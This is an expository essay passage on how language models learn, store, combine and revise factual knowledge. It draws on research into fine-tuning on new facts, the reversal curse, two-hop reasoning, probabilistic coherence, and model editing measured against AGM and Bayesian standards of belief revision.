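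A director's name chosen from a million equally likely names takes only 20 bits to store, so adding one more museum's director uses almost none of a large model's capacity. But a model without enough room for every fact stores the frequent ones first, according to findings collected in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. A model may therefore fail to store a fact as rare as Lindqvist's appointment either because it saw the fact too few times or because it had too little room.

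### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

After pretraining, a developer could fine-tune the model on questions and answers about the new director. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how well this works for real facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

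The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_\text{known}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_\text{unknown}}{N}.$$

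Here accuracy is a percentage, $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two variables count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should reduce its accuracy to 36.4%.

The damage was much greater after 50 passes on unknown facts alone. The model then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had consistently got right before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Early stopping is therefore a good way to avoid false answers, but it leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

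When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new training data only partly prevented this. These experiments suggested that fine-tuning on unknown facts leads to wrong answers because it damages stored facts, rather than because it teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, as another explanation held.

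In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result on newer Qwen and Llama models and tested the explanations against each other. When they taught a model facts about invented places with realistic names, such as that "Bergadena" is in Greece, it forgot facts about real places such as Milan. When they gave the invented places random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A lack of room or a general habit of guessing should have caused errors in both cases. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones about similar things, which suggests that teaching a model about Lindqvist would put its knowledge of other museums' directors most at risk.

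Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts outside the training data by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. So the rise in false answers that Gekhman and colleagues found is real, but fine-tuning does not have to cause it. Models still learn new facts slowly. In the small experiments of *Autolearn* (2026), training helped most with facts that the model already got right some of the time. Results on new facts were uneven. Accuracy rose from near zero to 54% on a question about graphene but only to 6% on one about banana galaxies.

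### Rewriting a small text before training

Training a model for longer on the documents that contain a fact may not help it recall the fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining a Llama model with 1 billion weights for 100 passes over documents about particular subjects. The model kept getting better at predicting the text, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Models in the same study learned little or nothing about subjects that were rare in their earlier training.

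*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) instead uses another language model to produce the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found important. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the method, EntiGraph, which extracts the people, places and other things named in a small collection of documents, then prompts a language model to write about how they are connected. For the museum, this might produce one passage about Lindqvist and the trustees, another about Lindqvist and loan forms, and a third about his taking over from Okafor. The developer then continues pretraining the model on these passages.

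In the main experiment, GPT-4 expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text 350-fold, to 455 million. After training on the expanded text, a model could answer questions about the sources without consulting them. Training produced 80% of the accuracy gain that the model would have got from consulting the documents while answering. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a small collection, but GPT-4 had to expand the collection first. GPT-4 also contributed to the result, since it had the documents in its context when it wrote the new passages.

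### One announcement and many exposures

The registrar needed only one announcement. A language model also needs to see a fact only once while the text is in its context, but it usually needs many exposures in training before it can answer from its weights alone. Chang and colleagues' models trained on some passages only once, and most of the small gain then faded. Nobody would expect the registrar to forget her new director after an afternoon of reading about other things. But she has advantages that the experiments leave out, since she cares who signs her forms and will think about the appointment and hear the name again in the following weeks.

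She also doesn't need to hear the fact paraphrased. After hearing "The trustees have appointed Daniel Lindqvist", she can answer "Who is the director?" and address a letter to him. Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment suggests that models can depend less on paraphrases when they have already seen many similar facts in varied forms. Even then, their model trained on each of the less varied biographies hundreds of times.

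The registrar may also remember where she heard the news. Pretraining keeps no separate record of which document raised the probability of a name. A forged letter and a genuine staff page can both make "Lindqvist" more likely, and their effects end up in the same weights. The special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiment shows that marking where text came from can affect how much a model stores, but they did not test whether the model could later report a fact's source. To learn that the trustees made the announcement, a model would also need repeated exposure to text that mentions them. If the letter were later found to be forged, removing it from the training text would help only models trained afterward.

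## Whether a model's answers agree with one another

A model is consistent when its answers to reworded or logically related questions agree. After learning about Lindqvist's appointment, a model may be inconsistent, naming him in answer to one question and Okafor in answer to another. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, as it would be if it named Okafor every time. But where a question has only one right answer, a model that always gets it right must also be consistent.

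### The same question in other words

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested early fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. A model might have to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the name of a television network. For relations with one right answer per subject, they compared the model's answers to every pair of patterns. If a model named the same director in seven of eight wordings and someone else in the eighth, 21 of the 28 pairs would agree, and its consistency would be 75%.

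The larger version of BERT got 48.1% of facts right in the standard wording and 29.5% right in every wording. Its answers agreed in 61.1% of pairs of wordings. The task was easier because the model only had to choose from a list of possible answers. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

More recent models know far more, but wording still affects their answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from four benchmarks and on rewordings of them by GPT-4.1-mini, leaving out any rewording that failed automatic checks for a change of meaning. The models always chose their most probable next token, so differences between answers came from the wording and not from chance. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of a set of hard factual questions correctly in the original wording,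 and 38.4% when scored on its most common result across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, its result changed with the wording, between right, wrong and declining to answer. The overall score barely moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On school mathematics problems, where GPT-4.1 scored 94%, its result still changed with the wording for 15% of the questions.

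Some rewordings may have changed a question's meaning, but people who checked about 1,250 of them agreed that 92 to 98% did not. Stricter checks did not change the conclusions. Among six Qwen 3 models, the larger ones were more consistent. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered improved both accuracy and consistency, but some inconsistency remained.

The models in that study are no longer the strongest. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports high consistency for both models on 15 questions about bird flu, each asked in five formulations with 30 repeats. On 13 of the questions, GPT-5's answers to different formulations were more alike than its answers to repeats of one prompt. But this study measured how similar the answers were in meaning, and two long answers can be very similar and still differ on one date or name. Models are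 probably becoming more consistent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also finds that choices between gambles became more stable across generations of GPT models.

### The same question in another language

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick, for the same facts in several languages. It found that the models' answers were systematically unstable across languages.

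Models' answers differ between languages partly because the names differ. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), models hardly ever recall a fact consistently if they fail to connect the names that two languages use for the same thing. A model that learned about Lindqvist from English pages would need to recognise the museum's Vietnamese name before it could answer a Vietnamese question with his name. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also depends on the language family and the script.

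Teaching a model more facts does not necessarily make its answers agree. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but a method called DCO improved consistency most. DCO's improvement did not carry over when the models answered in their own words.

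Comparing such methods is difficult because a more accurate model's answers will agree more often anyway. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares pairs of answers separately depending on whether both, one or neither is right. Pairs with two wrong answers are useful because a model that names the same wrong director in English and Vietnamese is probably drawing on something common to both languages.

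### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Daniel Lindqvist is the director of the Alder Museum can answer both "Who is Daniel Lindqvist?" and "Who is the director of the Alder Museum?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on such a fact in one order could not answer the question that required the reverse order.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. The model saw each fact in 30 wordings. It also saw other facts in both orders, which could have taught it that such sentences are reversible. They then tested the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on new prompts.

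| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description it had seen only after a name, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did a smaller model trained on 40,000 documents.

The training loss permits this. Write $A$ for the name and $B$ for the description. Training on "$A$ is $B$" lowers

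$$-\log P_\theta(B \mid A),$$

while the reversed question depends on $P_\theta(A \mid B)$. If the model had a single probability distribution over pairs of names and descriptions, Bayes' rule would connect the two:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

But a language model assigns probabilities to texts, and "$A$ is $B$" and "$B$ is $A$" are different texts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the weight update changes how the network represents Barrington, so that it predicts the film from her name, but not how it represents the film. The loss for that sentence doesn't reward the model for being able to predict her name from the film later.

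Nearly all the GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues tested could reverse a relation with 100% accuracy when the sentence stating it was in the context. Their failure to reverse relations learned in training therefore doesn't come from an inability to handle the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this explanation against the order of the training text in a controlled experiment, and found that the order caused the failure. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

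Changing how the model trains can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a gain of about 70 percentage points on one task from a different fine-tuning objective. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, show the reversal curse less, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why. That paper also warns against testing models on reversals that don't logically follow. For example, "Lindqvist is a museum director" does not imply that a museum director chosen at random is Lindqvist, so a model is correct not to make that inference.

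Real facts often appear in both orders, which can hide the effect. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the child only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Web pages about Cruise mention his mother, but few pages start with her. Privacy training might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but models without any post-training showed the same gap.

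People also find it harder to recall a sequence such as the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a complete failure to reverse a single fact.

### Combining two facts

Suppose a model learns from one document that Lindqvist directs the museum and from another that he grew up in Uppsala. If it is asked where the museum's director grew up, which researchers call a two-hop question, it has to find Lindqvist's name and then use the name to find the city.

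A correct answer to such a question does not always show that the model combined facts. Its training text may contain a sentence about the director from Uppsala, which would let it answer without identifying Lindqvist. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

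In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The facts formed 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine two facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

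The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They also answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on correct answers was almost the same as the loss on answers taken from other questions, so these models gave the right city about as much probability as a wrong one.

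Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other real. For example, the researchers trained it on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect combination would have given about 64% correct answers. It got roughly 20%, which is well above chance and shows that a model can combine separately learned facts without written reasoning, though it usually didn't.

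One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. Information passes through its layers once for each token, so if the fact about the city sits in an earlier layer than the fact about the spouse, the spouse's name arrives too late to be used. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each kind, and the models still failed. They suspect the problem is the intermediate name, which the network may represent differently as an output and as an input. In training, the model learns to produce "Lindqvist" after "director", and separately learns what follows "Lindqvist". Written reasoning solves this because the name the model writes becomes part of its input.

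*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) supports that explanation. Zhang and Chen built networks that run their layers twice and pass the intermediate name to the second run as an input token. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly, while a standard network answered almost none. But when the networks were trained on every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) likewise found that a fact learned from simple questions was useless in a two-hop question unless it had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question.

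Combining facts is easier when they are in the prompt, but models can still fail. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu pretrained models of up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens and gave them three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The best models got about 50% right, where guessing would give 33%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The strongest commercial models do much better. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that they can reliably track data through five or six look-ups without written reasoning. This may be easier than combining two facts recalled from the weights, however.

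The difference matters less to users than it once did, because many current models reason in writing before they answer. It still matters for what a model has learned. The registrar can use what she knows about Lindqvist without first writing down his name. A model that has to write the name first has learned two facts but connects them only when it works through them.

### Probabilities that add up

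Consistency also applies to degrees of belief. If a model has a credence of 0.7 that Lindqvist is the director, it should have a credence of 0.3 that he is not:

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A).$$

Suppose instead that the model's credences are 0.7 and 0.6. Someone who acts on these numbers would consider $0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Lindqvist is the director, and $0.60 a fair price for one that pays $1 if he isn't. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.30, exactly one pays, so they get $1 back and lose $0.30 whoever runs the museum. If the credences were 0.3 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from them for $0.70 and collect $1, and they would again lose $0.30. Philosophers call this a sure loss, and a set of credences avoids it only if it obeys the rules of probability. Software that acts on a language model's probabilities can go wrong in a similar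 way. With credences of 0.7 and 0.6, a program that acts on anything above 0.5 would accept Lindqvist's signature if it had the model assess whether he is the director, and reject it if it had the model assess whether he isn't.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether models obey these rules. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In most items, models read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The rest were medical research questions. For each item, they asked the models ten questions, such as whether a given label applied, whether it did not apply, and which of the three applied.

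The researchers compared Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They read Qwen's credence both from the probability it gave to "yes" as the next token and from the number it wrote when asked for a probability. Qwen could not reason in writing before answering. The table covers 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation.

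| | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs, as measured by its next-token probabilities. For the label meaning that one sentence followed from the other, it gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not, which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. Jev did much better, but the probabilities it gave to the three labels one at a time added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Its errors were mostly on cases where its confidence was low, while Qwen's next-token errors were just as common where its confidence was high.

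The study is small and used only one wording for each negation. Jev's answers also differed by 0.06 on average between "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Other models may be more coherent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

People also violate some of these rules. According to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, their estimates for a claim and its opposite add up to about 1, but their separate estimates for three or more possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev's estimates for three labels also added up to more than 1, while Qwen's next-token probabilities added up to 0.71. The theory also predicts that people judge "Y or Z" more probable than "not X", but both systems gave it a lower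 probability.

Models can also give inconsistent answers when they judge an answer instead of producing one. Many did so in the experiments on Moore's paradox, where they first predicted a speaker's words and then interpreted them. Li and colleagues also compared yes-or-no questions with a choice among the three labels. The probabilities for the same label differed on average by 0.09 for Jev and by 0.13 for Qwen's next-token readings.

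### One belief or several

These failures may occur because the model holds one belief about the director but sometimes fails to retrieve it, as a person may briefly forget a familiar name. Or the model may hold no single belief, only many separate tendencies to complete different texts in different ways.

Faghih and colleagues prefer faulty retrieval as the explanation, because models that failed on the original wording often succeeded on another. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such cases similarly. But if one success in several attempts counts as knowing a fact, lucky guesses count too. A model that guessed right 20% of the time, independently for each wording, would succeed at least once in five wordings 67% of the time. If one stored answer lay behind the noise, taking the most common result across wordings should also help. Doing so raised GPT-4.1's score on the hard factual questions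 by 0.1 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 3.4. This evidence is not decisive either, because the researchers put all wrong answers in one category, so a right answer could lose to several different wrong ones combined.

In another test, seven models reworded each question themselves before answering it, and six then got more answers right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. This looks more like increased guessing than better access to knowledge.

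The reversal curse is harder to explain as faulty retrieval. A person who can't recall a name will often recognise it or find it more familiar than others, but the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The model could describe Barrington when given her name, so it did have the information, but it could retrieve it only when given her name. Such a state guides much less of what a model says and infers than the registrar's belief does, even if it is just as accurate.

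For well-known facts, which appear in many wordings and both orders, a strong model can reasonably be described as having a single belief that some prompts elicit more reliably than others. BERT's answers already fitted this description to some extent, since they agreed in 65.2% of pairs for facts it got right at least once and in only 48.1% for facts it never got right. For a fact like Lindqvist's appointment, which appeared in a few similar sentences, the model is more likely to have separate tendencies.

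It is less clear whether a model's credences are consistent. Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions about a case from a single number, which suggests that the decisions reflect one credence. But Qwen's next-token probabilities and the numbers it wrote erred in opposite directions on the same statements, so at least one of them is a poor measure of whatever credence it has.

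## What rational revision of a belief requires

Suppose the registrar at the Alder Museum believes that Ruth Okafor is the director and that the museum has only one director at a time. She then learns that Daniel Lindqvist is the director. The three claims cannot all be true, so if she accepts the new one, she has to give up one of the others. She will give up the belief about Okafor, but logic alone doesn't require this, because she could instead conclude that the museum now has two directors. A standard of rational revision has to explain why giving up the belief about Okafor is better and which other beliefs should change as a result.

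### Giving up as little as possible

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the leading theory of all-or-nothing belief change in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that $K$ contains what a person is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

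The theory describes three operations. Expansion, $K+p$, adds a sentence $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing. The registrar expands her beliefs when she hears that Lindqvist grew up in Uppsala, a matter on which she had no view. Contraction, $K\div p$, removes $p$ along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest. Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever conflicts with it. Levi's name is attached to the rule that builds revision out of the other two operations:

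$$K*p = (K\div \neg p)+p.$$

To accept that Lindqvist is the director, the registrar first stops believing that he isn't, and then adds the new belief.

The difficult part is the contraction. Her beliefs about Okafor and about the single post together imply that Lindqvist is not the director, so she looks for the largest parts of $K$ that don't imply this. In simplified form, one part keeps the belief about Okafor and drops the one about the single post, and another does the reverse. Both keep unrelated beliefs, such as the year the museum opened. If she ranks one part above the other, she keeps that part. If she ranks them equally, she keeps only what they have in common and loses her beliefs about Okafor and the single post.

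Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are for explaining and inquiring. A natural law is usually more entrenched than a single fact. The registrar should keep the belief that the museum has one director and drop the one about Okafor, because the first explains why a loan form needs only one director's signature and why the trustees name a successor when someone retires. However, AGM doesn't represent time explicitly, so the sentences in $K$ have to include dates for her to go on believing that Okafor was director in February.

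Philosophers dispute some of the theory's rules, especially Recovery, which requires that a person who removes a belief and later adds it back regains everything she lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later says that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs in both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. The belief set $K$ contains conclusions but not the grounds for them, and a language model's weights have a similar shortcoming.

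### Quine's web

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) describes a person's beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, some belief has to change, but neither logic nor the experience determines which. If the registrar finds a new contract with Okafor's signature, she could conclude that Okafor has returned, that someone forged the signature, or that she misheard the announcement.

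Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and that no belief is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. In practice, people prefer to disturb their system of beliefs as little as possible. If they looked for brick houses on Elm Street and saw none, they would revise the belief that there are some and leave physics alone. Quine called such beliefs peripheral, meaning only that people are likely to revise them first when particular experiences go against them. Central beliefs, such as those of logic and theoretical physics, are not so closely connected with particular experiences.

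AGM turns this preference for small changes into exact rules, but it holds logic fixed. Quine offered no procedure, but he thought people rightly choose between revisions on practical grounds, including simplicity.

### Updating credences

The usual standard for degrees of belief, or credences, is Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core requirements. Credences must obey the rules of probability, and they must change by conditionalization. To conditionalize on new evidence, a person sets her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add to 1.

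Suppose that before the meeting the registrar gives a credence of 0.5 to Okafor's staying, 0.3 to Lindqvist's replacing her and 0.2 to someone else's replacing her. She then learns only that Okafor has left. Her credence in Lindqvist should rise to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.2}=0.6,$$

and her credence in someone else to 0.4. Lindqvist was one and a half times as likely as the alternative before the news, and he still is, because the news doesn't favour either. Philosophers have extended the argument from sure losses, which supports the rules of probability, to support conditionalization as well. Others defend both requirements on grounds of accuracy, without any mention of betting.

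Hase and colleagues use a Bayesian model that learns by counting reports. Suppose that ten sentences say a woman studied at school A and two say she studied at school B, and that these are the only possible schools. The model adds one to each count, so that a school is never impossible merely because nobody has mentioned it. This gives

$$P(B)=\frac{2+1}{12+2}=\frac{3}{14}\approx 0.21.$$

One more report of B would raise the probability only to 4/15, or about 0.27. To reach 0.95, the model needs $n$ further reports, where

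$$\frac{3+n}{14+n}\ge 0.95,$$

so $n$ must be at least 206.

The change should also affect beliefs about her work. Suppose that 60% of people from A are architects and 10% of people from B are, and that her school is the only evidence about her job. Before the new reports,

$$P(\text{architect})=0.6\times\frac{11}{14}+0.1\times\frac{3}{14}\approx 0.49.$$

Afterwards, the probability that she is an architect is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.125. None of the 206 reports mentions architecture, but anyone who accepts them should now think this unlikely.

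The model needs so many reports because it gives them all equal weight. The registrar needed only one announcement because she gives an announcement from the trustees much more weight than a passing mention. A Bayesian can represent this by counting one announcement as many observations, but someone has to choose how many.

### Whether a model has to be coherent

Something without beliefs can't have irrational ones. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether standards of rational belief apply to language models before asking whether models meet them. They argue that logical coherence is the wrong demand to make of a model trained only to predict text. Its training text contains contradictions, so a model that captures the text well should contradict itself too. People have to be coherent because they are trying to represent a world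 that contains no contradictions.

Hofweber and colleagues think the demand can apply after developers train a model to be truthful, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be too loose a connection to the truth for the argument to work.

A Bayesian standard also needs a way to read off the model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and adding up the probabilities of every affirmative reply, $as(p)$, and of every negative reply, $ds(p)$. The credence is then

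$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to affirmative replies, 0.2 to negative ones and 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.75, the affirmative share once evasions are excluded. The measure doesn't work for a model that lies. It also depends on one reply at one moment, whereas a strong belief should be harder to overturn than a weak one. Experiments are needed to test whether beliefs with high scores are harder to overturn.

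### What an edit leaves out

Researchers who edit language models try to change a chosen fact, usually by adjusting the weights until the model completes the subject and relation with the new object. They often describe this as belief revision. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with that description, several of which arise before anyone has chosen an editing method.

The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose that every raven anyone has seen is black and that only one object in the world remains unobserved. If that object turns out to be a green apple, all ravens are black. In a world with billions of unobserved objects, the same apple would be almost no evidence for that conclusion. The school example also depends on a background assumption, that there are only two schools. With 100 possible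 schools and one added to each count, the model would need 2,068 further reports of B instead of 206. So a researcher can't call an edited model's odd conclusion irrational without knowing what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked this.

Many edits are also consistent with several possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. The registrar had the same problem when she knew only that Okafor had left. She derived her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 from her prior beliefs, but a benchmark doesn't include any prior beliefs. Even experts may disagree about how much a new fact should change their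 confidence in a related claim. For example, biologists who learn that a new species is a vertebrate have no agreed probability that it is venomous.

A typical edit consists of the words "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with nothing about who made the claim or why. Developers may want a model to accept all of their own corrections but resist false claims from users, and the usual tests don't separate these aims. AGM has a version of this problem. Its Success rule requires a revised set of beliefs to include the new sentence, however implausible, and some philosophers reject the rule for that reason.

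It can also be unclear whose belief an edit is supposed to change. If a model simulates many writers, or works more like a database, it may have no single view to revise. When an edit fails to spread to related answers, the failure alone doesn't show whether the editing method is at fault, the model is unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model is still imitating its training text.

### Whether training teaches a model to revise

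Editing a model means training it for a few steps on a sentence such as "The director of the Alder Museum is Daniel Lindqvist". If the model has one set of beliefs and can keep them coherent, some setting of its weights should reflect that it has learned this fact and adjusted its other beliefs to fit. Hase and colleagues doubt that the training steps would lead to that setting, because nothing in the model's earlier training taught it to turn one sentence into a full revision.

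Their first premise, that pretraining text is static, is true of the collection as a whole, although many of its documents describe change. A model that learns to predict corrections and obituaries may get better at using news in its context. But the loss on a page about Lindqvist measures only how well the model predicts that page, not whether the resulting change in weights also leads it to give the right answer about loan forms.

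The second premise is that human ratings are static too. If a rater approved the answer "Okafor" in February, the model won't learn from that rating to change that answer in April. Developers can collect new ratings, but the model would learn only the new answer from them, not how to revise the next one.

The third premise is that neither kind of training requires a model to absorb new facts over time. Hase and colleagues conclude that a little more next-token prediction is unlikely to trigger an ability the model never had to learn.

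The best reply to this argument is that an ability may develop without training that demands it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that models sometimes learn more from new statements when these carry the mark of a source that was reliable in earlier training. The data were artificial, the effect was small, and the researchers could not fully explain it. The effect also covers only part of revision. Giving more weight to the trustees' announcement would help a model accept Lindqvist's name, but the model would still have to change its answer about who signs the forms.

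Developers can also train models explicitly to revise beliefs rationally, which weakens the third premise for newer models. In *BASIL* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the models' own probability updates that came closest to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian flight recommender behaved almost like one, and that training on the true answers worked less well. The Bayesian model's middle layers encoded quantities from Bayes' rule, and its recommendations depended partly on those quantities.

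These models learned to update on evidence they received while answering, and this ability may not necessarily carry over to changes in their weights. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to edit a model's weights so that inserting a fact also changes the answers to related questions.

### A test against exact answers

To measure how far an edit falls short of rational revision, Hase and colleagues built an artificial corpus for which they could calculate the right answer. They generated its 204 million tokens from 100,000 Wikidata facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's school affected their probable occupation, and their birthplace affected their probable citizenship. Each fact appeared in ten simple sentences, at least six of which gave the correct object. Other sentences labeled a claim true or false, or used "and", "or" and "not".

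The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on five passes through this corpus, after which it could recall more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian counting model, like the one in the school example, to the same corpus. For each of 5,000 test cases, they gave the Bayesian model just enough evidence to raise the new fact's probability to at least 0.95. They edited the language model by adjusting a small part of its weights for 40 steps.

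The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question. An answer counts as right if it matches the Bayesian model's answer at that point.

| Question | Right before the edit | Right after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A different relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

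The edits changed the chosen sentence and left other subjects almost untouched, but they had almost none of the consequences they should have. In one case, the researchers changed the claim about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that inference. It also failed to accept the new claim about her school when the sentence ended in "is true".

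The 1% depends partly on the choice of Bayesian model, which predicts an occupation only from the school and pools the evidence from everyone who went there. The model gave no extra weight to sentences that directly stated the occupation of the person in question. Someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could choose a different Bayesian model as the standard. The museum would be a stricter test, because the authority to sign loan forms passes to whoever is director.

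The language model's small size is another limit. Even before any edit, the sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.22 on average, and editing barely changed this. The model had apparently never learned what "not" means, so its logical errors reveal little about editing. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better.

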